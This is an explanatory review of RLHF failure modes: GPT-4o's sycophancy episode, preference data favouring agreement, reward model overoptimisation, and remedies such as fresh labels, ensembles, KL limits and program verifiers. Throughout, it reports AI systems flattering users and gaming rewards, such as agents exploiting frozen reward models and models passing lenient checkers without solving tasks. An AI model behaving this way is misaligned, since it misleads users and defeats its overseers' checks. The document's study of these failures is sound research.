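In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

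The checks before release had the same weakness as the training because they relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small user trial went well. OpenAI relied on that trial and had no specific test for sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and let concerns about behaviour block a release. These steps address the problem directly, but OpenAI's account includes no measurements of their effect. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

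### A small preference with large effects

Newer measurements suggest that people's preference for agreement is weaker than the GPT-4o episode might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how strongly each answer agreed with them. The model's judgments matched human judgments about 92% of the time on 398 test examples.

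They applied this to three sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, by crowd-workers; Chatbot Arena, by visitors to a public website; and Community Alignment, by annotators in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
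|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is modest overall and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This qualifies Sharma and colleagues' result, because their analysis of HH-RLHF didn't separate valid claims from invalid ones. But Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, and their preference for agreement was about twice as large when the stakes were high.

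A small preference can still have a large effect on the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual goal of a high predicted reward r minus a penalty, with strength κ, for leaving the reference policy. For the best policy under this goal, the odds of agreeing with a false claim are

new odds = old odds × E[exp(r/κ) | agrees] / E[exp(r/κ) | corrects]

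where both averages are over the reference policy's answers. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a reward gap of 0.36. Suppose a reward model gives every agreeing answer this bonus, even when the claim is false, and the reference policy agrees with false claims 5% of the time. At κ = 0.5, the trained policy agrees 10% of the time. At κ = 0.1, it agrees 66% of the time. If the reference policy agreed only 0.1% of the time, the figure at κ = 0.1 would be 3.5%, so a model that is already confident about the facts is much harder to corrupt.

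The gap in average score can also be misleading. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 5. Corrections have a much higher average, and at κ = 5 training makes corrections more common. At κ = 0.5, training favors the rare agreeing answers that score 5 so strongly that the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of 30.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its level in the reference policy. In the 59% example, the penalty is 0.36. This targets the cause, but somebody still has to identify users' false claims, because a penalty on all agreement would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

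Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative annotators and a better balance of valid and invalid claims in the data. Community Alignment's near-zero gap is encouraging, but its prompts and answers also differ from those in the other datasets, so we can't attribute the small gap to the choice of annotators alone.

Replacing people with an automated judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a judge whose written criteria either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise these values showed 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. They had picked these values because they seemed likely to increase such agreement, and randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

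### Telling values from mistakes

A learner could correct for any of these biases if they were specified, but it can't infer them from people's choices alone. The labellers in the plug example chose B in 69% of the comparisons that had a winner. That is consistent with a person who values B more by 0.81 and has a rationality parameter β of 1. It is equally consistent with a person who values A more by 0.81 and has a β of −1, meaning that they tend to pick the option they like less. Both models give the same probability for every choice, so more comparisons can't distinguish them. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help much either, since the two differ only in their signs.

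Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that this problem is general. As Lang and colleagues summarise the result, a learner needs further assumptions to infer both what a person values and how they choose. Assuming that β is positive rules out the perverse reading above, but it doesn't account for some failures being invisible.

*Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various known biases and found that some of the biases made the reward easier to infer. Treating all these people as merely noisy did much more damage than the biases themselves. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further off. A learner that assumes they saw both concludes that the distant reward isn't much better.

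No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when demonstrations involve continuous actions, such as moving a joystick, an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the inferred reward wrong by a large fraction of the greatest possible error.

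Hong and colleagues' proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the recordings. If someone pushed the joystick to precisely 30 degrees, the proof assumes they had a sharp preference for that angle and not for 29.9 or 30.1. The preference is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour barely differs from the model, but it falls exactly where the data are. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and real people are surely not that precise.

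They then prove a bound that holds under stronger conditions:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ* and θ̃ are the parameters of the true and inferred rewards, π* is how the person acts and π̃ is how the learner assumes they act. The left side averages over possible sets of demonstrations, and the right side averages over the states the person visits. If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.08, and halving the divergence halves this limit.

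The main condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability, under both the true and the assumed behaviour, must be strongly concave in the reward parameters, where the constant c measures how strongly the logarithm curves. Roughly, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. The data must also be enough to identify the true reward if the learner knows how the person acts. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates the concavity condition, but many natural biases satisfied it in their experiments. In small grids and a moon-landing game, including tests with human demonstrations, small errors in the model of the person didn't lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

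This is a good reason to keep improving models of human behaviour, but it offers little protection against a bias that nobody has noticed. The same divergence can measure the error in the plug example, at least for comparisons with a winner. If labellers see every failure but press the wrong key 10% of the time, a learner that ignores these mistakes has a divergence of about 0.005. If labellers can't see B's hidden failures but the learner assumes they can, the divergence is 0.38, about 75 times as large.

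## Agents that exploit the learned reward

A reward model must also predict rewards for behaviour that nobody labelled. Some of those predictions are too high, and an agent trained to maximise predicted reward tends to find them. This happens even when the labels are accurate and unbiased, so correcting labeller bias, which is a separate problem, would not prevent it.

### Why the winner is overrated

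Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. A language model writes n answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Suppose the true reward X of an answer has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the prediction adds an independent error Z with the same average and variance. The errors cancel out over all the answers, but not for the winner, because an answer is more likely to come first if its error is in its favour. If X and Z both follow a bell curve, an answer with predicted reward x has an expected true reward of

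E[X | x] = x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Here the average true reward is half the predicted reward x. The best of 100 answers has an average predicted reward of 3.5 and an average true reward of 1.8.

This kind of error is disappointing but fairly harmless, since the true reward still rises as n grows. The true reward falls only if the reward model is badly wrong about something unusual. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is garbled text with a true reward of −3, and the reward model scores it at 10.

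| Answers to choose from | Winner's predicted reward | Winner's true reward | True reward if there were no garbled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | −1.1 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | −3.0 | 2.7 |

A test on ordinary held-out answers could easily miss an error that affects 0.1% of them. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse than the table shows, because once the agent finds a high-scoring answer, it produces that answer more often.

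### Training on a finished reward model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* had found that collecting labels only at the start of training could lead to endless rallies in Pong. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* tested reward models under more favorable conditions. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their most successful runs after all the labels had been collected, then trained new agents from scratch on these fixed rewards for 50 million steps.

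The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any of the nine games, even though a finished reward model should make a game easier to learn. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where their predicted reward rose sharply while their true score collapsed. The published curves show only one run for each of these three games, but this is the pattern to expect from the selection effect.

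The frozen reward model was good enough for the original agent because its labels came from that agent's play. A new agent explores differently and can reach situations where nobody checked the model. Another cause, according to Ibarz and colleagues, is that a comparison of two 25-step clips shows which clip is better but not which moment made it better. If the model spreads a reward of 1 for picking up a key over the ten steps before the pickup, an agent can walk halfway, retreat and approach again, earning 0.5 each time without touching the key.

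### What fresh labels can repair

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when labelling had stopped. While labelling continued, the true score sometimes dropped as the predicted reward rose, but only temporarily.

Fresh labels work because the agent soon uses a successful exploit so often that it appears in the clips the annotator sees. The annotator prefers the other clip in the pair, the predicted reward for the exploit falls, and the agent stops using it. Late in training, the annotator labelled about five pairs of clips per round. If an exploit takes up 20% of play, there is an 89% chance that at least one of those ten clips shows it. If it takes up only 1%, the chance is 10%. That may be tolerable in a game, but it is too slow for a rare action that does serious damage.

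New labels don't help if the annotator can't see what is wrong. If a plug only looks inserted, the annotator will again prefer that attempt, and the new labels will raise the reward for leaving the plug that way.

### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Measuring when optimisation starts to do harm requires knowing the true reward, but collecting enough human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, and optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

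They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold score R fitted these curves:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest score, 1, at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. Choosing among 22,000 gives d = 3 and a score of 0.75. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data already seen.

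Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, while α hardly changed. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times did not help. A larger policy started from a higher score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

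Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better within the range the labels cover, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

People make random mistakes when they label, and their labels can fail to express what they intend. The gold model's labels had neither problem, so the experiment leaves out both. The gold and proxy models may also resemble each other more than either resembles a person.

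### What later work confirmed and revised

Direct preference optimization trains no separate reward model, but it has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits such methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the downturn and may have made it worse.

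Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model where the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve, they prove that

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new prompt. If 2pM is 1,000, the gain can't exceed 3.7σ, and raising K above 6.9 doesn't change that limit. With a thousand times as many comparisons, the limit rises to 5.3σ, only 41% higher, and K can usefully rise to 13.8. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M.

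Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish. Aouad and colleagues selected among a fixed model's answers or reweighted them, and did not train a policy. Their theorem bounds the gain but does not explain why the true reward eventually falls.

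### Relabelling in rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested renewed labelling on small language models, again with a gold model in place of people. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model compared the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and policy.

After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds it stayed positive, although some overoptimisation remained and the gains levelled off after the third round. Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest round's labels also prevented the collapse, even though there were no more of them than in the first round, so the improvement came partly from having labels on current behaviour.

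The starting point for each new policy mattered even more. Restarting from the reference policy was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, because their answers had become too uniform for further training to change much. Gao and colleagues had predicted that k rounds would add βd log k to the gold score, which implies diminishing returns, but the formula assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy.

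### Ensembles, distance limits and Bayesian models

An ensemble trains several reward models and distrusts answers on which they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining the scores are limits or approximations of one formula:

r̃ = −κ log E[exp(−r/κ)]

The average is over the models' scores r, and κ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Suppose three models score a strange answer 4, 4 and 1, and all three score an ordinary answer 2.5. The strange answer has the higher plain average, 3 to 2.5. With the formula at κ = 1, its score falls to 2.0, below the ordinary answer's 2.5. As κ approaches zero, the formula's result approaches the lowest score.

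If all three models gave the strange answer a 4, the formula would change nothing. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensemble members share some failures even when their pretraining differs. It also cites work by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. In the tests by Wolf and colleagues, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was not significantly better than using the latest one. Ensembles did better with larger reward models, but they seem to supplement fresh labels rather than replace them.

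Limiting the distance from the reference policy takes fewer resources, but it protects much better against rare exploits than against common faults such as flattery. Always giving the garbled answer from the earlier example, which the reference policy gives one time in 1,000, would require a KL divergence of log 1,000 = 6.9. Always giving a bad answer that the reference policy gives one time in ten would require only log 10 = 2.3.

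Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It did not raise the gold score at a given KL distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Somebody still has to decide where to stop, and they can't rely on the predicted reward because it keeps rising.

The Bayesian reward model by Duan and colleagues is meant to reduce the errors themselves. It builds each reward from many non-negative features and pushes most of their weights towards zero. On a test where the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

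The evidence from trained policies is more limited. For each of two starting models, training with this reward improved results on five of eight benchmarks and worsened them on three. Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers. On average, they preferred the trained policy's answer in 51% of pairs and the original model's in 31%, but one expert preferred the original in 42% of pairs and the other in 20%. Because the experts compared the trained policy only with the original model, their ratings can't show whether training with an ordinary reward model would have worked just as well.

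### Which remedies survive noisy labels

The distance limit has the best evidence. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiments with labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them. The relation between data and peak score held, though the fit was slightly looser. They suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the pattern becomes clear.

Duan and colleagues trained their Bayesian reward model with 10% to 40% of labels wrong. At 40%, it ranked answers up to 16.7% more accurately than an ordinary reward model, and roughly matched one trained with 10% to 20% of labels wrong. This is encouraging, but measuring accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a weaker test than training a policy that can find and exploit the model's mistakes.

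Renewed labelling probably still works when the labels are noisy, but more slowly. In the Atari experiments, temporary drops in the true score were more common with noisy labels, yet the agents recovered. Wolf and colleagues' simulated labels contained no noise, so their results don't show whether this holds for language models.

Ensembles are the most doubtful case because members trained on the same wrong labels may all make the same mistake and therefore agree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes lowering the reward where the labels conflict as well as where the model is uncertain. This addresses the problem, but it could also steer an agent away from answers on which people reasonably differ.

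### Rewards checked by a program

If an arithmetic problem has a known solution, a program can check the agent's answer, so there is no learned reward to exploit. Most checks are less exact, and a program can accept a wrong answer just as a reward model can score one too highly.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two sets of findings that seem to conflict. In some studies, training still worked with a checker that was wrong up to 20% of the time. In others, training amplified even slight hacking, or systematic errors in the checker made learning stall or collapse. In the paper's own experiments, hacking increased when the same error recurred across many prompts, but this effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. This suggests that the earlier results differ because a trick learned on one prompt carries over to others through the shared weights, while isolated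 errors give the model nothing general to learn. Recurring and isolated errors resemble systematic bias and random mistakes in human labels.

Lenient checkers are particularly risky. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares deliberately weakened checkers with an exact one. Training on one lenient checker lowered the true reward in every replication, significantly in most, and a second lenient checker led to more hacking. The experiments used 4-billion-parameter models, one kind of task and one training method, so the size of these effects may differ in other settings.

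*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that earlier work dealt with models that passed a check without doing what was asked by adding a learned reward model or a language model to judge whether the answer fulfilled the request. Both kinds of judge make errors of their own, which a model can also learn to exploit.

Automatic checking therefore shifts the problem to the checker more often than it solves it. It is still worthwhile where the check is nearly exact, and engineers can read and correct a faulty program more easily than a neural network, once they notice the fault. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes models that should have stated a general rule but instead listed the label of every example, which their checker accepted. Its remedy, auditing some of the responses for correctness and using the results to adjust training,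 reduced hacking and increased correctness in simple one-step decision problems. The audits have to be more reliable than the checker, so people would probably have to do them on tasks that no program can judge well.
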